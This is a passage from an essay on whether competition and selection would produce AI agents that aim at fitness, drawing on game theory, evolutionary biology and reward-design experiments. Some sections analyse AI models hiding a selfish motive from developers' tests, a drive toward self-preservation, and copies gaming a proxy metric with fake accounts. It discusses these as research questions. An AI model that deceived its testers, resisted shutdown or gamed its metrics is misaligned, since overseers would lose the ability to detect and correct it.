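He describes three things that might prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between states or other powers, and defenses so good that a community can ignore its competitors. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, such a future is at least as likely as all three being missing. If each has a 50 percent chance of appearing when the earlier ones have not, the chance of such a future is at least 12.5 percent. But farming also shows that competition can transform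 the world without producing anyone who aims at fitness.

Hanson thinks the only way to avoid the outcome he predicts is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. This would require a strong government over the whole civilization, and it would work only until the civilization met expanding aliens. He also fears that such a civilization would slowly decay, and he doesn't think avoiding the outcome is worth these drawbacks.

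Competition may seem weak today because technology changes quickly. According to Assadi, a practice that is best at one level of technology may not have time to displace its rivals before the next level arrives. This is less of a problem for an abstract goal, because an agent that aims at fitness can drop an outdated practice and keep the goal. Its advantage therefore continues from one technology to the next.

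The more resources deliberation uses, the more the environment has to vary before agents with an abstract goal outperform agents with habits. Suppose an agent with inherited habits leaves two successors in familiar conditions and an average of half a successor in unfamiliar ones. Another agent works out what to do each time and leaves 1.9 in both, because thinking uses some of its resources. If all agents of a type face the same conditions in a given generation, the deliberate agents grow faster in the long run when unfamiliar conditions occur more than about once in 27 generations, and the agents with habits grow faster when they are rarer. A long period of technological stagnation could therefore favor habits, even if competition was fierce.

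### Selection by breeders

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would produce selfish AI systems, because such systems meet the standard conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs also meet those conditions. Breeders have made many kinds of dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from mating, while other breeders have deliberately bred fighting dogs. When people control reproduction, the traits they choose spread, whereas blind selection tends to favor creatures that protect themselves and seize resources.

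Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated in this sense, because developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, so a feature can spread even if the product that introduced it fails. AI systems would "go feral" if they began to copy themselves without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that truly Darwinian competition among such systems would be dangerous, but they think intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

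Their account fits models better than it fits personas, which users have spread without any developer choosing them.

Market competition doesn't have to defeat the breeders' intentions either. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers and regulators demanded safety. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its developers understand much less about how it works inside. They compare these developers to breeders before genetics, who knew nothing about DNA but could still select for the traits they wanted.

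Hanson's prediction also implies that agents would please developers as a means to reproduction, as they would the mobs and governments in his examples. The two accounts predict much the same behavior but differ about motives. One agent might serve its customers because it wants more copies of itself to run, while another just wants to serve them. Developers will copy both as long as both behave well. The first has an advantage if a new regulator or a new kind of customer takes over, because it will try to find out what they want, but it has a disadvantage if developers can detect its motive. If tests expose a tenth of such agents in each generation, and developers discard all of those, the desire for copies spreads only if agents that have it would otherwise be copied at least 11 percent more than agents that don't.

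A model that understood the tests might hide a selfish motive. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish model would do this, so deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. For a Darwinian explanation, models would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever selecting effectively against it. This is a good objection to the claim that selection creates the motive, but a weaker one to the claim that selection spreads it, because training might accidentally produce the motive in a model that could already hide it. Boudry and Friederich accept that such a model could be catastrophic, but they don't count this as natural selection.

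### When it pays to want something else

An agent's goal also affects how others treat it, if they can see that goal. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, studied agents that act on what they want, while selection depends on what they earn. They found that agents often earn more if they want something other than their own earnings.

In the earlier duopoly, two profit maximizers each produce 30 units and earn $900. If one firm visibly commits to producing 45, its rival's best reply is to produce 22.5. The price is then $32.50, and the committed firm earns $1,012.50 while its rival earns about $506. The committed firm gains because its rival cuts output, whereas the firm that produced 45 out of spite saw its profit fall because its rival stayed at 30.

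The rival has to believe the commitment. Once the rival has cut its output to 22.5, the other firm could earn about $1,139 by producing only 33.75, and a rival that expected this would not have cut its output so much. Hiring a manager with a suitable goal makes the commitment believable. A manager who values each unit sold at $22.50 more than the profit it earns wants to produce 45. An owner who cares only about profit should therefore hire a manager who also values sales. Heifetz and colleagues find that in almost every strategic interaction, players can gain by appointing a delegate whose preferences differ from their own.

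Their main theorem is that, in almost every game, some degree of almost any distortion, positive or negative, raises what the agent earns. The distortions include altruism, spite and overconfidence. Suppose the manager overvalues each unit by only $1.50. The firm then produces 31 units and its rival 29.5. If the rival had stayed at 30, the extra unit would have cost the firm only $1, because a small move away from the most profitable output hardly changes profit. But the rival's reduction of half a unit adds $15.50, so the firm earns $914.50. A population of pure profit maximizers with visible goals is therefore not stable, because an agent with a slightly different goal can earn more.

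The theorem assumes that players can vary their actions by small amounts and that their equilibrium actions are not at the limit of what they can do. For example, if two firms in a price war already run their factories at full capacity, a small change in a manager's goals might change nothing. Distorted goals are also useless if the players don't affect each other.

Heifetz and colleagues give a formula for the goals that evolve in a market like the duopoly when rivals' goals evolve too. If the two firms' products are almost interchangeable, both managers end up overvaluing each unit by about $18. Each firm then produces about 36 units and earns about $648, less than each would earn if both maximized profit. But a firm that went back to maximizing profit would earn only $576, because its rival would then produce 42 units.

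An agent with fitness as its fixed and visible goal is in the same position as that firm. If it could rewrite its goal and prove the change to its rivals, it would have a reason to stop aiming at fitness.

### Hidden goals and partly moral agents

If nobody can see an agent's goal, rivals can't respond to it. When a firm secretly wants to produce 45 units, its rival still produces 30, so the firm loses profit as the spiteful firm did. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, show that when goals are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, such as both firms producing 30 units. This is the best case for Hanson's argument, but even here, success depends on behavior. In an unchanging market, a firm that produces 30 units out of habit does as well as one that calculates its best output.

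Heifetz and colleagues also studied partial concealment, in which firms see each other's goals with random errors of limited size. In their example, the population still doesn't settle on profit maximization.

Dekel and colleagues find that when everyone can see everyone else's goals, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the duopoly, each firm would then produce 22.5 units and earn $1,012.50, instead of producing 36 and earning $648. One reason for the difference is that the duopoly calculation allows only one kind of distortion. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes newcomers that copy the established type's behavior when they meet it but cooperate with each other. In the duopoly, they would produce 36 units against ordinary firms and 22.5 against each other. They could displace the ordinary firms, unless the more complicated strategy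 cost too much to learn and carry out.

Agents may also meet their own kind more often than chance would predict, as relatives do when they live close together. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out what selection favors in this case when goals are hidden. Let σ be the chance that a rare newcomer meets another of its kind, and let π(*x*, *y*) be what an agent earns by doing *x* when the other does *y*. Selection favors agents that maximize

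(1 − σ) × π(*x*, *y*) + σ × π(*x*, *x*).

The second term is what the agent would earn if the other did the same. Alger and Weibull regard such an agent as partly moral, because it gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. In the duopoly, each firm would produce 90/(3 + σ) units. If σ is zero, each produces the usual 30. If σ is one half, each produces about 25.7 and earns about $992. If σ is one, each produces the collusive 22.5.

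Copies of one AI model that deal mostly with each other would have a σ close to one. A copy that cared only about its own earnings would produce too much, and its type would do badly. Selection here works against agents that count only themselves, but an agent that counts its copies could still aim at fitness. A firm that valued its rival's profit at σ times its own would choose the same output in this duopoly, much as Hamilton's rule gives weight to a relative's offspring.

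### Declared values and allies

Hanson later revised his prediction because a visible goal can attract partners as well as intimidate rivals. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose main job is to make a good impression. Coalitions help their members gain long-term influence, and an agent can show which coalition it supports by treating something as sacred. Different agents therefore need to declare different values. If they all announced that they wanted more descendants, nobody could tell from this which coalition each one supported. Hanson now expects evolved values to be closer to present human values than he had thought.

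Agents may still privately want only long-term evolutionary impact, but how much this matters depends on how closely others watch them, since an agent whose actions don't match its declared values risks being accused of hypocrisy. Suppose a coalition increases its members' growth by five percent, but living up to its values slows that growth by three percent. A hypocrite whom nobody catches gains the full five percent, while a sincere member gains about two. If the coalition can check everything its members do and expels hypocrites, an agent that secretly wants descendants has to behave exactly like a sincere member, so selection can't favor one over the other.

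Hanson also allows that in some stable arrangements, agents that maximize reproduction might happen to promote other things people value. But he thinks such an arrangement would be hard to maintain for long and could drift toward supporting different values.

### Patience instead of a desire for descendants

Agents with goals other than fitness may still gather resources and protect themselves, because resources help with almost any goal and an agent usually has to exist to achieve its goals. Boudry and Friederich quote the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that AIs "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people explicitly build them otherwise.

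An agent might want to build as many monuments as possible and not mind when. If its wealth grows by ten percent a year, it can build more by waiting, so it invests everything. For the first two centuries it may do exactly what an explicit fitness maximizer would do and grow just as fast. An impatient agent that spends one percent of its wealth on monuments every year has only about 13 percent as much as the patient one after 200 years. Selection works against the impatience, not the desire to build monuments. Similarly, in Blume and Easley's economies, patient people with accurate beliefs keep their share of wealth.

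Patience can therefore partly replace a desire for descendants. Among shortsighted agents, goals make a large difference. One that likes monuments builds them immediately, while one that likes growing keeps growing. Selection should change agents' goals most before patient planners become common, and a planner that can pass on its goals accurately might preserve whatever goals it has by then.

But to get what it wants, the monument builder must eventually start building, and from then on it grows more slowly than an agent that only wants descendants. Assadi describes the same problem in space, where colonizers that use resources for anything besides copying themselves might gradually lose out to those that don't. If a colony can defend what it has claimed, it can safely use some of its resources for other things.

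If a rival offered to build ten times as many monuments in return for the agent shutting itself down, the monument builder should accept if it trusts the rival. The fitness maximizer should refuse, unless the rival also offered to make enough successors that the maximizer would count as its own. If either agent could double its number of successors by giving up any interest in monuments, the monument builder should refuse and the fitness maximizer should agree.

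Selection removes a goal other than fitness faster when the goal uses more of the agent's resources. Suppose an agent sets aside a trillionth of its resources in each generation for the welfare of other creatures, and otherwise grows as fast as a competitor that sets aside nothing. After a million generations, its resources are smaller than the competitor's by about one part in a million. If it sets aside one percent instead, it has less than a twenty-thousandth of the competitor's resources after a thousand generations.

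## Whether a deliberate maximizer can do without proxies

An agent that sets nothing aside for monuments or other creatures still has to decide whether to spend this year's income on computing power, customers or guards. It can't see how many descendants each choice will lead to, so it uses something it can see, such as its bank balance. The balance is a proxy, a quantity that the agent pursues or measures in place of the one that matters. Using a proxy doesn't necessarily mean that the agent isn't aiming at fitness.

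That conclusion conflates three claims: that nobody can observe fitness when making a choice, because it depends on the future; that nobody can compute it, because too many things could happen; and that an agent must therefore value something else for its own sake, as people value food and company. The first is nearly always true and the second is usually true, but the third doesn't follow from them. A chess player can't see a checkmate thirty moves away or calculate every line of play, so she counts pieces, with a pawn as one point and a queen as nine. She will still give up her queen to force checkmate, because she uses the points only to estimate her chances of winning. An agent that aims at fitness could use its bank balance in the same way.

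We can conclude that the agent has to value money itself only if we also assume that agents leave more descendants when they care about such proxies for their own sake. That assumption is true of some agents, mainly those that can't correct their own mistakes.

### An exact stand-in for distant descendants

In simple conditions a stand-in can lose nothing at all. Reproductive value is the weight of an individual in a given state, measured by its expected contribution to the distant future population. Suppose agents are either small or large. In each period, a small agent leaves on average 0.5 small agents and 0.5 large ones, and a large agent leaves 2 small ones and 0.5 large. Let a small agent be worth 1 and a large one *v*. If the population grows by a factor λ per period, each agent's successors must together be worth λ times as much as the agent:

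0.5 + 0.5*v* = λ

2 + 0.5*v* = λ*v*

The only solution with a positive *v* is λ = 1.5 and *v* = 2. The population grows by half each period, and a large agent is worth two small ones. An agent that can have either two large successors or three small ones should therefore choose the large ones, because their total value is four and that of the small ones is three.

Counting descendants gives the same answer after a delay. The three small agents have three descendants after one period and about 11 after four, while the two large ones have five and about 15. The ratio settles at four to three in favor of the large agents. The agent can find this out without looking several periods ahead, by adding up the values of the successors that each option provides immediately. The option with the higher total also leaves more expected descendants at any sufficiently distant date. The agent can weigh risks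 in the same way. If a small agent could try an upgrade that makes it large with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise destroys it, the upgrade would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A small agent is worth 1, so it should try.

In the 1980s, the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston used this method in behavioral ecology to compare dangers that have no obvious common scale. A small bird in winter risks starving if it hides and being caught by a hawk if it feeds. They worked backward from the end of the winter, valuing each level of bodily reserves by the offspring the bird could expect if it behaved optimally from then on.

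For example, suppose that on the last day of winter hawks kill 5 percent of the birds that feed, while hunger kills 20 percent of the thin birds that hide and 1 percent of the fat birds that hide. A thin bird should feed, for a 95 percent chance of surviving, and a fat bird should hide, for a 99 percent chance. If all survivors have the same prospects in spring, a fat bird's expected fitness that morning is 0.99 times a survivor's, and a thin bird's is 0.95 times. So on the day before, a thin bird should accept up to about a 4 percent risk of death to become fat, if it could otherwise stay thin in safety. Biologists do this arithmetic to predict behavior, but the bird needs only habits that roughly match the answer.

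The values are exact only while the numbers used to calculate them stay the same. Suppose the price of computing power rises and large agents now leave 0.5 small successors instead of 2. Large and small agents then leave the same successors, so they are worth the same, and three small successors are better than two large ones. An agent that kept using the old values would choose wrongly. If it knew in advance when the price would rise, it could work backward from that date to find the right values, but if the rise was unexpected, it would have the wrong values until it noticed.

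Reproductive value also averages over risks, so the agent needs a different calculation if one disaster can strike all its descendants. When success depends on competitors, reproductive values change with the population. If strains beat one another in a cycle, the agent has no fixed score to approximate.

Some biologists use "fitness proxy" in a stricter sense. Lion and Metz define it as any function of a type's traits and environment that has the same sign as invasion fitness. Such a proxy shows whether a type can spread, but not necessarily which of two types spreads faster. One example for a disease is the number of new infections that each infected host causes, minus one. Suppose that hosts with one strain cause 0.3 infections a day and stop being infectious at a rate of 0.2 a day. Each host then causes 1.5 infections, and the strain initially grows at a rate of 0.1 a day. With another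 strain the rates are 1.0 and 0.8, so each host causes only 1.25 infections, but the strain initially grows at 0.2 a day. The proxy is positive for both strains, which correctly indicates that both can spread, but it is higher for the slower one.

### Experiments with programs that aim at something else

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto tested whether a learning program can end up with more fitness by aiming at something other than fitness. They chose a measure of fitness, used reinforcement learning to train programs on thousands of different rewards, and looked for the reward that led to the most fitness.

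In one experiment, a program moved around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty program couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for being thirsty. The best penalty was small, about 0.04 when rewards could range from −1 to 1. Some other rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the programs didn't eat often enough.

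In another experiment the food was in boxes, and in one version the boxes were empty for the first half of the program's life. The best of 54,000 rewards encouraged the program to open boxes anyway. The program spent its first 10,000 steps on what looked like play, and when food appeared it had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them. A program rewarded only for eating had to learn this after the food appeared.

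In a later experiment, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird that looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see it without going there. The bird plans ahead, but it assumes that its current observation tells it everything, so it ignores where it has just looked. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same test for longer and added a bird that kept track of the places it had already searched.

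| Bird | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps | Worms per 10,000 steps in the longer test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Random moves | 60.5 | 60 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 | 745 |
| Keeps track of searched places | not tested | 1,153 |

The bird that aimed only at eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It expected food where it had found food before, and since the next worm was never in the same place, it got stuck. The best reward gave a little weight to eating and much more to actions that the bird hadn't taken recently. This reward made the bird search the corridors systematically, although its beliefs about food were as wrong as before.

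But the bird that kept track of its search, with no bonus for novelty, ate about 55 percent more than the bird with the best reward. The bonus made up for a defect in the other bird's picture of the world. Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern when the bird could see the worm but could only plan a limited number of steps ahead. When it could plan moderately far ahead, a bonus for novelty helped greatly, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning. When it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. They conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a goal that differs from its designer's.

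Someone also has to find the helpful reward. Singh and colleagues simulated many lives and judged each reward by the fitness it produced, so the experimenters were aiming at fitness even though their programs weren't. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's own life. A deliberate maximizer with a poor memory could likewise adopt the rule "go where you haven't been lately" because it leads to more descendants, and drop it after getting more memory.

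### Why people enjoy eating

Evolution had to work with limited agents too. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people care about anything except successful descendants. (This is Larry Samuelson, not the Paul Samuelson who criticized the Kelly rule.) In their model, a person decides whether to take an opportunity, such as a chance to eat, and then either succeeds or fails, where success means living long enough to reproduce. The person takes the opportunity if

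*y* + δ > 0,

where δ is her estimate of how much it raises her chance of success, and *y* is the pleasure of eating, on a scale where success is worth 1. Samuelson and Swinkels show that *y* should be zero if she judges the evidence perfectly. With almost any imperfection, some other value of *y* gives her a better chance of success.

Suppose that after several good years she thinks taking a steak from a jealous rival would lower her chance of success by three percentage points. Taking it would actually raise her chance by two, because famine can return even after a long period of plenty. She leaves the steak if *y* is zero, but if *y* is 0.04, the pleasure corrects her mistake and she takes it.

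Evolution could have corrected the belief instead, but that is much harder. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favor whichever taste works best, however complicated the reason. Building knowledge of vitamin A and its effects into a brain takes far more trial and error. People can't work it out from their own lives either. Suppose a habit raises the average number of surviving children from 2 to 2.1, and the standard deviation among people with the same habits is 1.5. It would take about 1,800 people with the habit and 1,800 without it for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Samuelson and Swinkels credit Robson with a related point, that an agent who learned only from its number of descendants would have too small a sample to learn much.

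A fixed pleasure is a crude correction, because people's judgment is better in some situations than in others. A hunter may know a lot about the danger of today's hunt but little about next year's famine. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why food is harder to resist when it is in front of us. Suppose eating a steak gives a pleasure of 0.03, and leaving a visible steak uneaten causes a discomfort of 0.04. At the table, these favor eating by 0.07, so only strong evidence will stop the hunter. When he is deciding whether to go hunting, no steak is in sight, so only the 0.03 counts and his knowledge of the danger has more influence.

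All of this assumes that people apply one rule to every kind of evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that the problem is trivial without this assumption, since evolution would only have to make people prefer success to failure and reason correctly. An agent that discovered it forgot about famine too quickly could revise its estimate of the danger and would not need a taste for steak.

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) consider a different limit. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument with limited range and precision, used to rank actions. Suppose a person can feel happiness from 0 to 10 and can't notice differences smaller than 1. If the scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 baskets, harvests of 500 and 550 produce happiness of 5.0 and 5.5, which feel the same. If it covers only the range she can currently expect, say 450 to 550,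 they produce 5 and 10, which feel very different.

Rayo and Becker find that evolution favors a happiness scale whose reference point moves with the person's opportunities. Habits and comparisons with other people are two ways of setting that point. The finding fits an observation mentioned in Collins's *The evolution of happiness*, that a fortunate event normally makes people happier only briefly. Readings on such a scale help a person choose between two harvests this year, but they can't be used to compare this year with last year, because the scale has moved. Someone whose goal was a high reading could get one by lowering her expectations. A computer can store a number to sixteen digits, so it has less need for a moving scale, though its estimates may be too rough for most of those digits to mean anything.

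### Contraception and the difference between a goal and an estimate

An agent can want a proxy for its own sake, or it can treat the proxy as evidence about something else and revise it when the evidence changes. The two kinds of agent behave alike until the proxy stops leading to the goal, as when contraception keeps sex from leading to reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 percent of the time. An agent that wanted sex only as a means to offspring would value an encounter at about 0.02 offspring. It would value the encounter at nearly nothing once it learned that a contraceptive was in use, whereas people usually still want sex when they know this.

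In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky describes an agent whose only goal is reproduction. It would eat because it had concluded that food was necessary for reproduction, and would stop eating candy when candy became harmful. If humans were like this, women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until they used more resources than they contributed, and would then kill themselves. Yudkowsky argues that, contrary to a common objection, such an agent would not starve for lack of a separate desire for food, as long as it knew that starving prevents reproduction. Nor would it need a separate sense of curiosity. It would investigate things without a specific purpose if it knew that doing so tends to help it reproduce.

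Yudkowsky thinks a pure maximizer is possible in principle, but that it "would fall flat on its face" without detailed knowledge of what leads to reproductive success, such as the benefits of returning favors. Biologists have had much of this knowledge for only about a century. Before then, brains learned from rewards that came soon after an action and had usually accompanied reproduction, such as the taste of fat. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get those rewards. Evolution couldn't replace the whole system with a single goal, because it works by small changes to what already exists.

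His argument explains why people have many desires, but it doesn't imply that a designed agent must have them. In the comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Quintin Pope points out that ancestral humans had ideas such as family and children but no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so evolution could not select for brains that valued it. An AI system can read the definition and the disputes about it before it makes its first decision.

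Evolution can also replace an outdated proxy, but this takes generations and doesn't change the desires of people already alive. Shoshannah Tekofsky predicts in the same discussion that birth control will cause selection for the desire to have children, because a sex drive no longer guarantees them. An agent that treats the proxy as an estimate can correct it in one step.

### When a fixed rule wins

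Revising an estimate takes time and effort, and the new estimate may be worse than the old one. Suppose a rule inherited from thousands of earlier agents is right in 98 percent of cases, and a test the agent can run itself is right in 95 percent. If the agent always follows the test, it makes more than twice as many mistakes as it would by following the rule.

A deliberate maximizer can do better by using both the rule and the test. Suppose there are two possible answers, the rule is right 98% of the time, and the test is right 95% of the time. If they disagree, the odds that the rule is right are (0.98/0.02) × (0.05/0.95), or about 2.6 to 1, so the agent should still follow the rule. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also contradicts the rule, the odds fall to about 0.14 to 1, and the agent should abandon it. This agent will usually look as if it were following a habit.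 It will act differently from an agent that follows the rule out of habit only in the rare cases where it has enough contrary evidence, and treating the rule as an estimate lets it choose better in those cases.

Whether the second test is worthwhile depends on how many successors the agent would lose by doing it. Suppose a wrong choice loses the agent 10 successors. After one contrary test, the rule still has about a 28 percent chance of being wrong, so an agent that follows it loses 2.8 successors on average. With the second test, the agent will be wrong only about 5 percent of the time and lose 0.5 on average. It should therefore do the test if it would lose fewer than about 2.3 successors by doing so. When a predator is already attacking, the agent may lose more than that through the delay alone, and it does better to flee first.

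A strict rule can also be the best design for a simple machine. Suppose a maximizer sends out a million tiny probes, each with too little computing power to estimate its own fitness. It might give them a bonus for visiting new places, as the experimenters did with the simulated bird, and no concept of descendants. The maximizer would then have deliberately made successors that are adaptation executors. The disadvantage appears when conditions change. If new places become dangerous, the probes will keep visiting them unless someone can still send a correction.

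### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a 2023 review by Yohan John and co-authors, calls this proxy failure and finds it in offices, markets, brains and animal signals. For example, when French officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail, people cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. In such cases, according to the review, a regulator with some goal rewards or selects agents by a proxy, and the agents get better at raising the proxy, whether or not this serves the goal.

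A maximizer becomes a regulator once it has successors to manage. Suppose it gives its copies computing time in proportion to the number of customers they sign up. Signing up a real customer takes an hour, while creating a fake account takes ten minutes. Copies that create fake accounts get six times as much computing time as the others. If new copies inherit the practice, it will spread, even if it began as an honest mistake about what counts as a customer. The maximizer can switch to a better measure, but its copies may learn to get around that one too. John and co-authors call this kind of race a proxy treadmill.

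Some replies to the review questioned whether one can attribute goals, and therefore failures, to something like natural selection. An explicit fitness maximizer avoids this difficulty because it has a goal that its proxies can fail to serve. Other replies recommended using diverse proxies, which helps if the proxies have different weaknesses. A copy that can fake accounts may be unable to fake payments, but if it can fake both in the same way, the second proxy adds little.

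A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose an agent compares a thousand plans whose true values average 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and the errors in its estimates also have a standard deviation of 3. The plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 24 but a true value of only about 17, because choosing the highest estimate tends to favor plans whose value the agent has overestimated.

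An agent that knows how reliable its estimates are can allow for their errors. Suppose plan A has an estimated value of 20 with a typical error of 1, and plan B has an estimated value of 22 with a typical error of 6. If most plans are worth about 10, the best guess is that A is worth 19 and B about 12, so the agent should choose A. An agent that had made the estimate itself its goal, as some fitness-seekers would do with their score in training, would choose B, and B would be the better choice for that goal.

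### Whether values are only compressed strategy

The AI researcher Millidge argued in a talk in December 2025, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, that much of what we call human values is a set of proxies. Cooperation is a strong competitive strategy, but working out exactly when to cooperate is too difficult for people, so they use rules such as "don't steal", which summarize what the calculation would usually show, that other people will punish a thief. An agent with enough computing power could do the calculation every time. Millidge expects that such agents would still cooperate, perhaps always, but thinks they wouldn't have values in the sense moral philosophers discuss.

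The simulated birds support part of this argument, since their bonus for novelty became useless once they could plan far enough ahead. But competitors, unlike worms, change their behavior in response to an agent's better planning. Two equally capable agents can't both predict each other by complete simulation, because simulating a rival, including the rival's own simulations, takes more computing than the rival uses, and two agents can't each use more than the other. Giving both agents more computing power doesn't remove this problem.

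They could still look for a good strategy without simulating each other. Suppose two agents deal with each other over repeated rounds. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, it gets five points and the other gets none. If there is always a 90 percent chance of another round, and neither will ever cooperate again after a betrayal, an agent that keeps cooperating will get 30 points on average, while one that betrays the other will get only 14. In this case, an agent that calculates its best strategy will do what an honest person would do anyway, as Millidge expects.

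But suppose both know there will be exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, a calculating agent defects because nobody can punish it afterward. Its equally capable partner foresees this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every round before it. Two perfect calculators therefore defect throughout and get 100 points each, while two agents that value cooperating with a cooperative partner for its own sake get 300 each.

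A calculator does better against one of these faithful agents. It cooperates for 99 rounds, defects in the last and gets 302 points, while its partner gets 297. If agents meet at random, can recognize each other's type, and multiply according to their scores, calculators spread when rare and decline when common. The population settles at about 99 percent faithful agents and 1 percent calculators. In this example, values survive among agents with unlimited computing power because they lead to cooperation that calculation would undermine.

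A calculator could get the same 300 points with another calculator if each could prove that it would cooperate in the last round as long as the other had cooperated until then. Reading each other's code might make such proofs possible, and Millidge suggests that AI systems may be able to monitor one another's thoughts. But an agent could give such a proof only if it had made itself unable to reconsider in the last round, when defecting would earn it two more points.
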